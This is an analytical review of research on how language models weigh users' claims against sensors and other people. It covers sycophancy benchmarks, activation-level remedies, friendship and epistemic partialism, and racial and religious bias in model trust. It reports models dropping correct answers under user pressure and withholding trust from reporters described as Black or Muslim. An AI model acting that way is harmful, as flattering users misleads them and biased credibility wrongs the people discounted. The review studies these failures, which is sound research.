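A large negative interaction could mean that a model discounts a sensor because a person has contradicted it. The paper doesn't report how large the interaction was.

Zhang and colleagues also tested their account by nudging the arrow away from the user's answer and toward the correct one, which flipped 80.2% of the models' wrong decisions. Nudges of the same size in random directions flipped none in 802 trials, which puts the true rate below 0.4%.

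This contrast is weaker support than it seems. The nudge is designed to raise one letter's score and lower another's, and calculating it requires knowing the correct answer. A random nudge in a space with thousands of dimensions barely moves along the directions that affect those scores. The experiment confirms how the final scores determine the letter, but the same nudge would presumably work on a model that had seen no sensor data.

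### Could the models read the sensors?

A model that can't interpret the sensor data has good reason to follow the user, because the user's claim is the only evidence it can use. Most people would also believe someone who handed them 14 motion statistics and said the wearer was sitting down.

The models' accuracy without any user claim is therefore crucial. Zhang and colleagues report it only in a check on their remedy, where accuracy from sensor data alone ranged from 28.6% to 40.5%. These percentages match 72 and 102 correct answers out of 252, so they seem to cover the whole benchmark. Random guessing would average 63 correct answers. Accuracy on motion data was probably lower than the overall figures. For example, a model that answered 60% of the smart-home and health questions correctly would need only 26% on motion data to reach 40.5% overall.

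In another experiment, the researchers removed the part of the activations through which the user's claim affected the answer, and accuracy on motion data rose from almost zero to between 5% and 30%. This also suggests that the models didn't understand the sensor data, because they didn't switch to the sensor's answer when they stopped following the user.

Llama is further evidence because this version had no post-training, yet it still followed the user in 90% of the motion conflicts. A program that continues text will naturally pick "sitting" after a sentence about sitting and a list of numbers it can't use. The paper's discussion describes the failure on numerical data as a limit on encoding, not a judgement about credibility, although its subtitle refers to models that "trust users over sensors".

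The smart-home logs are different. Removing the user's influence there raised accuracy from between 8% and 38% to between 44% and 63%. Qwen3-4B and Llama had apparently extracted useful information from the log, which the user's claim then overrode. Their accuracies were 44% and 46% with the user's influence removed, but only 13% and 23% under the researchers' remedy, which makes a model largely ignore both sources. The lower figures give some idea of how often default answers are right, so lucky defaults alone probably don't explain the two models' higher accuracy.

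This is the study's best evidence that authority inversion is a matter of trust, although it comes from only 48 conflicts built on eight scenarios. The health readings suggest otherwise, since no model followed the user in more than 15% of those conflicts. Shapira and colleagues found that models abandoned correct answers because of a lookup tool's output, which also suggests that models don't generally distrust machines whose output they can read.

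The speaker was always the user, never a friend or a stranger, so the study can't support the group-chat author's claim that models treat friends differently from sensors. The researchers also planned a version that replaced the sensor data with an observer's report in words. That version would have come close to comparing a person with a device as the source of the same information, but the paper reports no results for it.

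### A remedy that resembles guessing

Zhang and colleagues propose a remedy called geometric authority calibration. In the layers that carry most of the user's influence, it blends the model's normal activations with those from a prompt that contains only the question and the options. The setting they report gives most of the weight to the second set.

On motion data, the method raised accuracy from between 0% and 1.6% to between 21.9% and 27.5%. Guessing among four options gives 25%. With 64 or 80 questions in each dataset, a guesser's score would typically differ from 25% by about five points, so none of the four results differs noticeably from chance. The method hides the sensor data along with the user's claim, so its accuracy should be at chance.

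The remedy beat a prompt that asked for step-by-step reasoning, which reached 4–13% accuracy on the same conflicts. But the user was wrong every time, so any method that made the models ignore the user and guess would have beaten the prompt. The remedy also reduced accuracy when there was no conflict, from 28.6–40.5% to 23.0–29.0%. The researchers present it as a proof of concept and say a usable version would need more precise interventions.

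### When the model has read the evidence

A fairer test uses evidence the model has already interpreted correctly. In *Talked Out of the Truth*, Islam, Okuyama and colleagues (2026) asked five models questions about images and kept only the questions that each model answered correctly without pressure. They then repeated those questions with a message from the user supporting a wrong answer. The images showed clocks, pathology samples, mathematical figures and scenes that invite racial stereotypes.

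The user's message took one of five forms: it simply asserted the wrong answer, described it as the user's belief, expressed strong confidence in it, claimed authority, or appealed to what other people think. The table shows how often each model switched to the user's answer when the message came with the question.

| Model | Assertion | Belief | Confidence | Authority | Other people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
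| GPT-5.4-Mini | 79% | 30% | 18% | 51% | 39% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 60% | 36% | 14% | 52% | 38% |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 31% | 12% | 10% | 18% | 15% |
| Mistral Small 4 | 67% | 44% | 53% | 65% | 69% |
| Grok 4.2 Reasoning | 53% | 29% | 25% | 39% | 39% |

A plain assertion was the most effective form for every model except Mistral, and expressions of confidence were usually the least effective. When the researchers reworded the messages to check this ranking, assertion and authority stayed on top, but the order of the weaker forms was less certain. Models may treat a plain assertion as one of the facts in the question and "I believe" as an opinion they can reject.

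In a second version, the model answered first and the user then objected. Grok's average rate fell from 37% to 11%, but Claude's rose from 40% to 51%. Answering first evidently protects some models but not others.

The clock trials come closest to a conflict between a person and an instrument. When the message came with the question, GPT-5.4-Mini gave up the correct time in 51% of trials, Claude in 47%, Grok in 40% and Gemini in 12%. It is hard to guess the time on a clock correctly, so these models had probably read the clock and then accepted the user's version. But the samples are tiny, with 9 to 17 clocks for each of these models.

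The models often misread clocks, which may also justify some of this deference. Even Gemini, the best of them, read only 17 of the original 62 correctly. A model that misreads about three clocks out of four should usually believe a person who disagrees with it. The researchers kept only the clocks that the model had read correctly, so deferring to a person who disagreed looks entirely harmful.

The models gave way most on the pathology images. When the user objected afterwards, Claude adopted the wrong answer in 96% of trials, GPT-5.4-Mini and Mistral in 86%, and Gemini in 59%. But these were yes-or-no questions, and the models' accuracy without pressure was only 53% to 66%. A model would score 66% if it could answer 32% of the questions from the image and guessed on the rest, getting another 34% right by chance. About half of the correct answers that the researchers kept would then be lucky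 guesses, and at 53% accuracy about 90% would be. Keeping only correct answers therefore doesn't guarantee that the model based them on the image, and a model that guessed has little basis for rejecting the user's objection.

A further experiment fits this explanation. Islam and colleagues took cases where a model had given way to all five messages and replaced its reasoning with the correct reasoning it had produced without pressure, leaving the user's message in the prompt. This restored 79.2% of the answers on the mathematical figures but only 31.4% on the pathology images. They suggest that the mathematical answers depend on a chain of steps, which the restored reasoning supplies. On pathology, they attribute the failure to how the model describes the image and to its deference to the user. Weak knowledge of pathology would produce the same difference, because reasoning based on a guess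 would do little to keep the model from giving way.

Proprietary models may resist pressure better than the open ones that Zhang and colleagues tested. In *Moral Sycophancy in Vision Language Models* (Rabby, Papon and colleagues, 2026), users disputed 13 models' moral judgements of images without offering new evidence. On average, open-source models gave way 33.5% to 42.9% of the time, and proprietary models 7.3% to 16.4%.

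### Who is in a position to know?

Designers often have good reasons to give a sensor priority over a person, but the right choice depends on which one has better access to the fact in dispute.

A person knows more than any device about their own pain. If a patient says her knee hurts while her heart rate is normal, the heart rate is at best an indirect sign of what she feels. Zhang and colleagues make the same point about fatigue, emotion and comfort, and suggest that a single health system could rely on sensors to detect an irregular heartbeat and on the user to report how hard a run felt.

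Current models are also poor at inferring such states from devices. *HiMe* (2026) describes a health assistant that works with wearable devices. In one test, models wrote summaries from wearable data alone, and another model scored them against people's own reports of fatigue, readiness and stress. The best model scored 46%. Gemini 3.5 Flash scored only 14.6%, though it scored 94% on a test of analysing the data. The comparison treats the self-reports as correct, so it can't prove that they are, but it does show that a summary of wearable data can't replace asking people how they feel.

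Intentions are similar. Suppose a man says he is going for a run this morning, while a bed sensor shows he is still lying down. The sensor correctly detects where he is, but it doesn't measure what he plans to do. He could be fooling himself, and a record of past mornings might justify some doubt, but the reading itself doesn't contradict him.

A model should also believe the person over the sensor when the sensor is probably broken, and repeated disagreements can be evidence of a fault. In the earlier example, Ana was right 80% of the time and the door sensor 95%. If a broken sensor gives random readings, the two will disagree on 23% of evenings when the sensor works and on 50% when it is broken. If 5% of such sensors are broken, one disagreement raises the probability of a fault to 10%. Disagreeing on three evenings out of three raises it to 35%, and on five out of five to 72%. A model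 that always sided with the sensor would miss the fault, and so would one that judged each evening separately. This calculation assumes that Ana's reliability is well established. If she might be lying every evening, the same disagreements could be evidence against her instead.

A sensor reading should outweigh a person's claim when people can't perceive the fact at all. Suppose a carbon monoxide alarm sounds and a resident says the air smells fine. Her statement is true and sincere, but carbon monoxide has no smell, so it has no bearing on whether the gas is there.

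Some apparent conflicts arise because the person's claim and the sensor reading are about different things. *Exploring Self-Tracking Practices of Older Adults with CVD* (2026), a study of people with cardiovascular disease, found that participants usually trusted their bodies over their devices. One exception was a 73-year-old woman who felt breathless, saw that her oxygen level was still high, and decided to rest instead of seeking help. The reading didn't disprove her breathlessness or rule out every cause that needs attention. A model that treated the reading as contradicting her report could dismiss a symptom because a different measurement was normal.

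### Checking instead of choosing

What to believe and what to do can also come apart. The resident might add that her alarm often goes off for no reason, which is relevant and may well make a false alarm the likelier explanation. Cheng, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Yield*, give a rule for deciding whether to act on a claim that is true with probability π:

expected loss from accepting = (1 − π) × cost of accepting a false claim

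expected loss from rejecting = π × cost of rejecting a true claim

If ignoring a real leak is 1,000 times as bad as leaving the building for nothing, the resident should stay only if the probability of a false alarm is above 99.9%. A model can therefore agree that the alarm is probably false and still advise her to go outside. That advice wouldn't show a bias toward machines over people.

The rule also lets an agent ask the speaker or inspect the world, and it assigns a loss to each. For example, a household robot is looking for a saltshaker, and a user says it is in a certain cabinet. With no other information, accepting and rejecting the claim both have an expected loss of 0.5. Asking has a loss of 0.25 and looking has a loss of 0.10, so the robot looks. It finds a bottle and a plate but no saltshaker, so it rejects the claim. With these losses, looking is the best choice whenever the probability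 that the user is right is between 10% and 90%.

The researchers tested the rule in a text-based simulation with 972 user corrections, half of them true and half false. In Zhang and colleagues' benchmark, the user was always wrong, so a policy of always distrusting the user would have scored well. The even split prevents this. Accepting every correction was wrong half the time, and inspecting settled every claim correctly in a little over one action on average.

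The robot does not need to check constantly if it knows where things usually are. When the researchers gave it counts of where objects had appeared in training, it inspected less often and made only four errors in each of two tests, one with 340 scenarios and the other with 308. The errors did little harm, because every version of the robot eventually finished every task.

These robots followed hand-written rules, and the tests involved no language model, real people or physical sensors. The comparison between looking and asking was also inconclusive. A version that could only accept, reject or ask performed equally well overall from 63 of 77 starting points, and the average difference could have been due to chance. Looking was also more reliable than it would be in a real kitchen, because opening a simulated cabinet always gives a complete and accurate list of its contents. A real camera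 can miss a saltshaker behind a plate, so the robot would still have to decide how much to trust its own observation.

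## When is it unfair to believe one person over another?

Believing one person over another is fair when that person is more likely to be right, and clearly unfair when the reason is prejudice. Friendship is harder to judge, because some philosophers argue that good friends should think better of each other than the evidence supports. In experiments, language models have trusted people differently according to their age, gender, religion or race, although the racial differences vary a lot between models. These experiments don't vary people's relationships or have two people contradict each other, so they are only indirect evidence about relationship-based bias.

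### The case for believing better of a friend

Suppose a man hears that his friend Sam slept with someone and then ignored their calls, knowing how much it would hurt them. The philosopher Sarah Stroud used this example in 2006 to argue that friendship places demands on what people believe. Simon Keller had reached a similar conclusion in 2004. Mason (2023), in *Epistemic Partialism*, reviews the debate that followed. The argument has four premises:

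1. A good friend questions the story harder than a stranger would and looks longer for an innocent explanation.
2. A good friend does this sincerely. Someone who defends Sam in public while privately thinking the worst of him is not really on his side.
3. The friend therefore ends up with a better opinion of Sam than the evidence supports, and a better one than he would form of a stranger on the same evidence.
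4. Ordinary standards of reasoning forbid beliefs that go beyond the evidence.

If all four are true, being a good friend can require believing irresponsibly. Stroud supports the argument by claiming that friendship rests on esteem for the other person's character, and that commitment to a friend includes protecting that esteem when we hear something bad about them.

Keller puts more emphasis on what friends do for each other. In his example, Eric goes to hear his friend Rebecca read her poetry at a café where most of the poetry is poor. Eric would expect a stranger's poems to be bad, but Keller thinks he should not expect this of Rebecca's and should listen for their strengths. Knowing that a friend thinks well of her could encourage Rebecca to keep writing. In *Belief for Someone Else's Sake*, Keller (2018) restates the view that some perfectly good friends are willing to regulate their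 beliefs to benefit each other, even if this makes the evidence less likely to support those beliefs.

Both philosophers describe a mild bias. Eric may still decide that the poems are no good, and Sam's friend may still conclude that Sam behaved badly.

### Knowing someone's character is evidence

One reply disputes the third premise. Sam's friend knows things about Sam that a stranger doesn't, so the friend and the stranger don't have the same evidence.

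Suppose one person in five would treat a lover this way, and the person telling the story is right 80% of the time. Under the log-odds rule, a stranger gets −1.386 + 1.386 = 0, which is a 50% probability that the story is true. If the friend's long experience of Sam justifies a starting probability of 5%, he gets −2.944 + 1.386 = −1.558, or 17%. He is right to doubt the story more than the stranger does, and doing so is not bias.

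Partialists accept this, as Mason explains, but think friendship can demand more. If Sam's friend settles on 10% instead of 17%, he has shifted the log-odds by a further 0.64 because Sam is his friend. Partialists defend this extra shift, which is relationship-based bias as defined at the start.

Kawall (2013), in *Friendship and Epistemic Norms*, argues that they haven't shown it to be a demand of friendship. People want a friend's belief in their honesty to come from remembering times when they told the truth even though lying would have been easier. Praise given regardless of the facts is worth little, and Rebecca would stop taking Eric's compliments seriously if she learned that he was bound to like her poems.

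Kawall also raises a dilemma for Stroud. If a flattering belief about Sam doesn't help sustain the friendship, friendship doesn't require it. If it does help, then to that extent the friend loves an improved image of Sam instead of Sam himself.

Selective attention explains some of what Keller describes. Eric may notice a clever metaphor in Rebecca's poem that he would have missed in a stranger's, and his belief about the metaphor is true and justified. Kawall acknowledges that this reply has limits. A listener who notices ten strengths and no weaknesses in a friend's poem, when he would have noticed five of each in a stranger's, will probably misjudge the poem as a whole.

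According to Mason's review, other critics dispute the second premise, arguing that loyalty consists mainly of attitudes other than belief, such as hope and trust. Eric can expect a poor reading, hope he is wrong and still turn up to support Rebecca. Mason adds that a friend can support someone in public and criticise them in private without being a hypocrite.

Another difficulty is that being Sam's friend is no evidence that Sam is innocent, so it seems to be the wrong kind of reason to believe that he is. Partialists can answer that friendship gives people a reason to develop a habit of thinking well of their friends, not a reason for any particular belief. But the habit persists even when accuracy matters. In one of Kawall's examples, a person keeps assuming that a friend has his drinking under control, and so fails to see that the friend needs help.

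The psychological evidence that friends do think this way is also weaker than it looks. Stroud cites studies of "positive illusions" in couples, but Kawall points out that the researchers treated people's self-ratings as accurate. If a talented woman underrates her abilities, a partner who rates them accurately would count as having an illusion about her.

The replies allow a friend to give Sam the benefit of the doubt when there is little evidence, but they cast serious doubt on the claim that the friend must go further. The argument's appeal seems to depend largely on cases where the friend actually knows more.

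### A friend's word against the evidence

Sam says nothing in his own defence, but Shelby, a student in an example from *Reframing Epistemic Partiality*, does. She did much better than usual in an exam, which is evidence to her friend Mateo that she cheated. She has told the teaching assistant that she studied extra hard, which Mateo can't check. He thinks she probably cheated, but feels that he owes it to her as a friend to believe that she didn't.

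*Giving the Benefit of the Doubt* defends trust in such cases. A friend who is innocent knows that she is, so someone who trusts her can learn the truth from her even when the other evidence suggests she is guilty. But trust has this advantage only if the friend is innocent, which is what Mateo is trying to find out.

A denial is stronger evidence of innocence when a guilty person would be less likely to make it. If innocent students always deny cheating and guilty ones deny it 90% of the time, a denial adds only ln(1/0.9), or 0.11, to the log-odds of innocence. But if Mateo knows that his friend Shelby usually admits wrongdoing, and would have denied cheating only 40% of the time had she done it, her denial adds ln(1/0.4), or 0.92. Mateo is therefore justified in believing Shelby more readily than a stranger would, because their friendship has given him evidence about her habits.

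*Epistemic Partialism and Taking Our Friends Seriously* (2024) proposes that friendship requires taking friends seriously instead of being biased towards them, and argues that this view avoids important objections to partialism. For Mateo, taking Shelby seriously could mean hearing her explanation and looking for ways to confirm it. A language model could do the same for everyone whose claim it assesses.

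### Does extra belief in one person wrong another?

The partialists' examples mostly leave out people who lose when a friend gets the benefit of the doubt. There may be no such person in the case of Rebecca's poetry reading, but in Sam's case there is the lover whose calls he ignored. A friend who dismisses the story about Sam also dismisses what happened to the lover.

Miranda Fricker's *Epistemic Injustice* (2007) describes one form of unfairness, testimonial injustice, in which a speaker receives less credibility than they deserve because of prejudice. A hearer commits it if he discounts a witness's account because of her accent, but not if he discounts it because he thinks she was too far away to see, even if he is wrong about the distance.

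This definition concerns giving someone too little credibility, while favouritism gives someone too much. When two people contradict each other, the difference largely disappears. Suppose Ana and Ben are each right 80% of the time and make opposite claims. Their fair weights, 1.386 each, cancel out, so each has a 50% chance of being right. If a model doubles Ana's weight, the total is 2.773 − 1.386 = 1.386 in her favour. If it instead weighs Ana fairly and ignores Ben, the total is 1.386 − 0 = 1.386. Both errors lower the model's estimate of Ben's chance of being right to 20%, and he would need another equally reliable witness to get back to even.

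Ben has a legitimate complaint even if the model gave his claim its proper weight and overrated only Ana's, because he loses an even dispute for a reason unrelated to the truth. One could argue that the model has not prejudged him, which may affect how much blame the mistake deserves and perhaps whether "testimonial injustice" is the right name for it. He would have no such complaint if the model overrated Ana on a subject where nobody disagreed with her, though someone who relied on her claim might.

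Prejudice often does wider damage than favouring a single friend, because members of a group face it from many hearers. Favouritism can have a similar effect when influential people mostly befriend each other. Mason raises this worry about partialism and asks whether anyone can defend partialism without defending a kind of nepotism in belief.

A commercial language model has the same problem on a larger scale. Someone who is fond of Ana judges only a few disputes, but a similar bias in a widely used model can affect everyone who resembles Ben.

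### Whom models trust with money and children

*A Closer Look at How Large Language Models "Trust" Humans* (Lerman and Dover, 2025) measured trust through decisions about how much to risk on someone in five scenarios: rating a senior manager, lending money to someone starting a business, donating to a person's nonprofit, joining a guide's trip and leaving a child with a babysitter.

Each description presented the person as high or low in competence, benevolence (concern for others) and integrity. It also gave the person's gender, age (20, 40 or 60) and religion (Christian, Jewish or Muslim). Lerman and Dover ran each of the 144 combinations 12 times per scenario in each of five models from OpenAI and Google, for 43,200 simulations in total. The model first commented on the person, then gave an amount of money or time (or, for the manager, ratings of trust), and then filled in a questionnaire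 about the person's competence, benevolence and integrity. About 1,000 human participants, roughly 200 per scenario, answered the same questions.

Both models and people distinguished good descriptions from bad ones, and competence and integrity usually increased trust in both groups. The models reacted more strongly. In the manager scenario, their competence ratings differed by an average of 3.58 points on a five-point scale between the high and low descriptions of competence, compared with 1.57 points for people.

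In the loan scenario, people's ratings of benevolence and integrity were more strongly correlated (0.87) than GPT-5's (0.48). People may therefore be more inclined than GPT-5 to assume that a kind person is also honest.

The loan scenario also produced some of the largest demographic differences. The table shows how each factor changed the recommended loan, in thousands of dollars, with the other factors held constant. A dagger marks estimates that are not statistically significant.

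| Who decided | One more point of competence | One more point of integrity | Male, not female | Aged 60, not 20 | Jewish, not Christian | Muslim, not Christian |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | +16.5 | +9.9 | +5.4 | +23.2 | +3.0† | −6.2 |
| o3-mini | +17.6 | +10.3 | +7.3 | +34.7 | +13.9 | −0.6† |
| GPT-4o mini | +5.9 | +4.8 | +2.7 | +16.6 | +1.7 | −5.0 |
| Gemini 2 Flash | +7.2 | +11.5 | +1.9 | +10.8 | +2.6 | −0.3† |
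| Gemini 1.5 Pro | +10.8 | +14.0 | +7.7 | +14.5 | +13.1 | +0.9† |
| People | +4.1 | +8.9 | −4.3† | −4.2† | +4.5† | +3.7† |

For GPT-5, being 60 instead of 20 was worth as much as 1.4 extra points of competence. A lender might defend part of this, since older borrowers may have more savings or experience. Lending a Muslim borrower $6,200 less than a Christian one with the same qualities is much harder to defend. The manager, trip and babysitter scenarios showed little demographic bias, with a few exceptions for individual models.

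Lerman and Dover conclude that the models have stronger and more systematic demographic biases than people. The age effects support this, because all five models strongly favoured older borrowers and people didn't. But the human data are too noisy to show that people were less biased on gender and religion. Only 201 people took part in the loan scenario, compared with about 1,700 runs per model, so a human bias had to be much larger to reach statistical significance. The estimated gender effect in people is −$4,300, larger in size than the estimates for two of the models.

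The study measures willingness to rely on a person, which is related to but different from believing them. A lender can believe everything an incompetent friend says and still refuse them a loan. The borrower in this scenario was always the user's friend, so the results also can't show whether a stranger would have received less.

### Setting a report aside

An experiment by Arnold and colleagues comes closer to testing belief. It uses the urn game that the earlier formula for second-hand evidence came from. One urn contains mostly red chips and the other mostly blue, and the model has to judge which urn the game is using. The model sees one chip from that urn. Another participant draws a second chip from it and reports the colour, perhaps untruthfully. The reports are true 80% of the time, but the model doesn't know this.

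Before combining the evidence, the model rates the reporter's reliability from 0 to 1. The researchers kept the chips and reports the same and changed only the reporter's description, such as "a Black male professor" or "another participant, who is left-handed". They tested 22 descriptions on ten configurations of OpenAI and Anthropic models, with 30 sessions for each pairing.

A stated reliability of 0.6 indicates distrust but still gives the report some weight, whereas 0.5 gives it none. A large share of answers were exactly 0.5, and at most 1.4% in any configuration fell between 0.5 and 0.6. If models reached 0.5 by becoming gradually more suspicious, more answers would have fallen just above it. Arnold and colleagues conclude that a model first decides whether to assess the reporter at all, and then how much to trust them. They say that a model "declines" when it answers 0.5.

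The average trust a reporter receives combines the two decisions:

average trust = trust when assessed − share declined × (trust when assessed − 0.5)

The table shows both decisions for six of the configurations. Each configuration had 150 sessions with reporters described as Black and 150 with reporters described as white. "Effort" is how much reasoning the model does before it answers.

| Configuration | Declined: Black / white | Trust when assessed: Black / white | Gap in average trust |
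|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna, high effort | 46% / 9% | 0.85 / 0.81 | −0.094 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, low effort | 34% / 13% | 0.84 / 0.81 | −0.044 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra, low effort | 35% / 47% | 0.99 / 1.00 | +0.055 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 76% / 73% | 0.93 / 0.93 | −0.014 |
| Claude Sonnet 5, high effort | 39% / 29% | 0.78 / 0.76 | −0.018 |
| Claude Opus 5, high effort | 0% / 0% | 0.91 / 0.86 | +0.050 |

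At high effort, Luna declined to assess reporters described as Black five times as often as those described as white, but gave them slightly higher trust scores when it did assess them. An auditor who dropped the declined assessments, scored 0.5, as neutral would conclude that Luna favoured Black reporters. Comparing average trust can also hide the problem. Luna declined to assess the Black male professor in 27% of sessions and the white one in 10%, but both had an average trust score of 0.77 because the Black professor's scores were higher in the remaining sessions.

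The loss of information is larger than the gap in average trust suggests. In a game where each urn is 80% one colour, Luna's figures give a claim an average weight of about 0.48 in log-odds when the reporter is described as Black, compared with 0.71 when the reporter is described as white, so the description removes about a third of the claim's value.

This problem seems specific to certain models. Luna, the smaller of the two OpenAI models, is the only model in the table with a clear racial gap in declining. Opus never declined, and Terra declined white-described reporters more often. Claude Fable 5.1 had a different problem. In prompts that also gave the reporter's gender and status, a safety layer stopped it before it wrote anything in 66% of sessions with Black-described reporters and 41% of sessions with white-described ones.

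An answer of 0.5 also may not always be a refusal to judge. Many models cited the lack of a track record for the reporter, and some inferred that a true report and a false one were equally likely. This is a defensible starting point when nothing is known about the reporter. But a model should apply this reasoning to everyone, and Luna applied it far more often when the reporter was Black.

Arnold and colleagues relate this bias to Fricker's testimonial injustice, but they attribute it to a different cause. They suspect that it comes from training models not to use race in their judgements. A model trained this way can comply by ignoring the reporter's race and assessing the report as usual, or by discarding the report as well. Luna's explanations fit the second possibility. In one, it gave a reliability of 0.5 after writing that it did not adjust for the participant's race, gender or profession.

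Whether the explanations mentioned identity also depended on the word used to describe the reporter. Luna mentioned identity in 65% of the cases where it declined a reporter described as "Black". It declined reporters described as "Indigenous" even more often, but mentioned identity in only 3% of those cases. In Spanish, the models' explanations mentioned identity for *afrodescendiente* but never for *negro*. The experiment didn't compare differently trained versions of the same model, so it can't confirm that the training caused the bias.

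### Instructions and track records

Two obvious remedies made matters worse. Arnold and colleagues first warned Luna, running at low effort, that the participant's reports were not always accurate. Luna then declined 72% of reporters described as Black, up from 34%, and 37% of those described as white, up from 13%. The gap widened from 21 to 35 percentage points, although in log-odds it grew only from about 1.2 to 1.5. For the second remedy, they told the model to treat the description as irrelevant and assess the participant like any other. It then declined between 63% and 93% of reporters in every group, including those with no description.

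The researchers had more success when they gave models a reason to be accurate and a way to learn. The same reporter made twelve reports, and each round scored the model's stated reliability:

score = 1 − (stated reliability − outcome)²

The outcome is 1 if the report was true and 0 if it was false. A model that always answers 0.5 scores 0.75 per round. When a reporter is truthful 80% of the time, the best answer is 0.8, which scores 0.84 on average.

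Scoring alone didn't help Luna. When it never learned which reports were true, it declined in 97% to 100% of first rounds and stayed at 0.5 throughout. This is understandable because answering 0.5 guarantees a score of 0.75, while answering 0.8 scores only 0.36 if the report is false.

When the game revealed the true colour after each round, Luna's stated reliability climbed from 0.51 to 0.76. It followed Laplace's rule of succession, which estimates reliability as

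(true reports + 1) / (all reports + 2)

With no reports, the rule gives 0.5. After eleven reports, about nine of them true, it gives roughly 0.77. Luna applied the rule equally to reporters described as Black and reporters described as white when their records were identical.

Opus started from the opposite presumption, giving the Black-described reporter 0.90 and the white-described one 0.82. It then corrected both towards the record. By the last four rounds, the racial gap was below 0.02 in at least four of the five configurations that played the full game.

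Scoring also stopped Fable's refusals. Without scoring, the safety layer blocked 23% of sessions when the reporter was described only as Black and 7% when the reporter was described only as white. With scoring, it blocked none of 120 first rounds. If the earlier percentages come from 30 sessions each, they represent seven refusals and two, a difference that could be due to chance. The evidence that scoring stopped the refusals is therefore stronger than the evidence that it removed a racial gap.

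These results suggest that a model is fairer when it can check what people have told it, but in ordinary use nobody reveals the answer after every claim. A model could also build an unfair record by checking some people more than others. If it verifies Ben's claims whenever he disagrees with Ana but never verifies hers, it will record only his mistakes, and Ana will keep the trust she started with.

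### One assistant, two people

Suppose Ana and Ben are flatmates who use the same AI assistant. Ben says he gave Ana his half of the electricity bill in cash, and Ana says he didn't. If the assistant believes Ana because her past claims about money have usually turned out to be true and Ben's haven't, it is using evidence. If it believes her because she chats with it more, it wrongs Ben, whether it overrates her or underrates him. Ben also has reason to worry if Ana is the one asking, since models tend to side with the user.

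If the assistant says it can't judge, it treats both people alike but may not affect them equally. For example, if the shared budget shows Ben as owing the money until someone changes it, refusing to assess his claim leaves him in debt. The assistant should say how credible each account is and what evidence would settle the matter, such as a record of a cash withdrawal on the day in question. If there is nothing to check, it can record the payment as disputed.

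In a workplace, the people making conflicting claims can also differ in rank. Suppose a manager tells the assistant that an employee never submitted a report, and the employee says she sent it on Friday. The manager may have the authority to decide what the assistant works on, which files it may share and whether it drafts a warning letter. That authority to give instructions has no bearing on whether the employee sent the report.

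The employee knows whether she pressed "send" on the report, and the manager knows whether he saw it arrive. Both could be telling the truth if a filter caught the message. An assistant with access to the mail log should check it before accepting either account.

Rank could still affect credibility indirectly. A manager who oversees the submission system may know that it was working on Friday, and the assistant should count that knowledge as evidence. It should give the same weight to a junior technician who knows the same thing.

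Authority and credibility are hard to separate when an instruction contains a factual claim. A manager who writes "Write to her about the report she failed to submit" is asking the assistant to contact the employee and also to accept that she didn't submit the report. Models may be especially prone to accept the claim along with the instruction, since they respond strongly to wording that resembles an instruction. The assistant can follow the instruction without endorsing the claim by writing that the manager has no record of receiving the report and asking the employee when she sent it.
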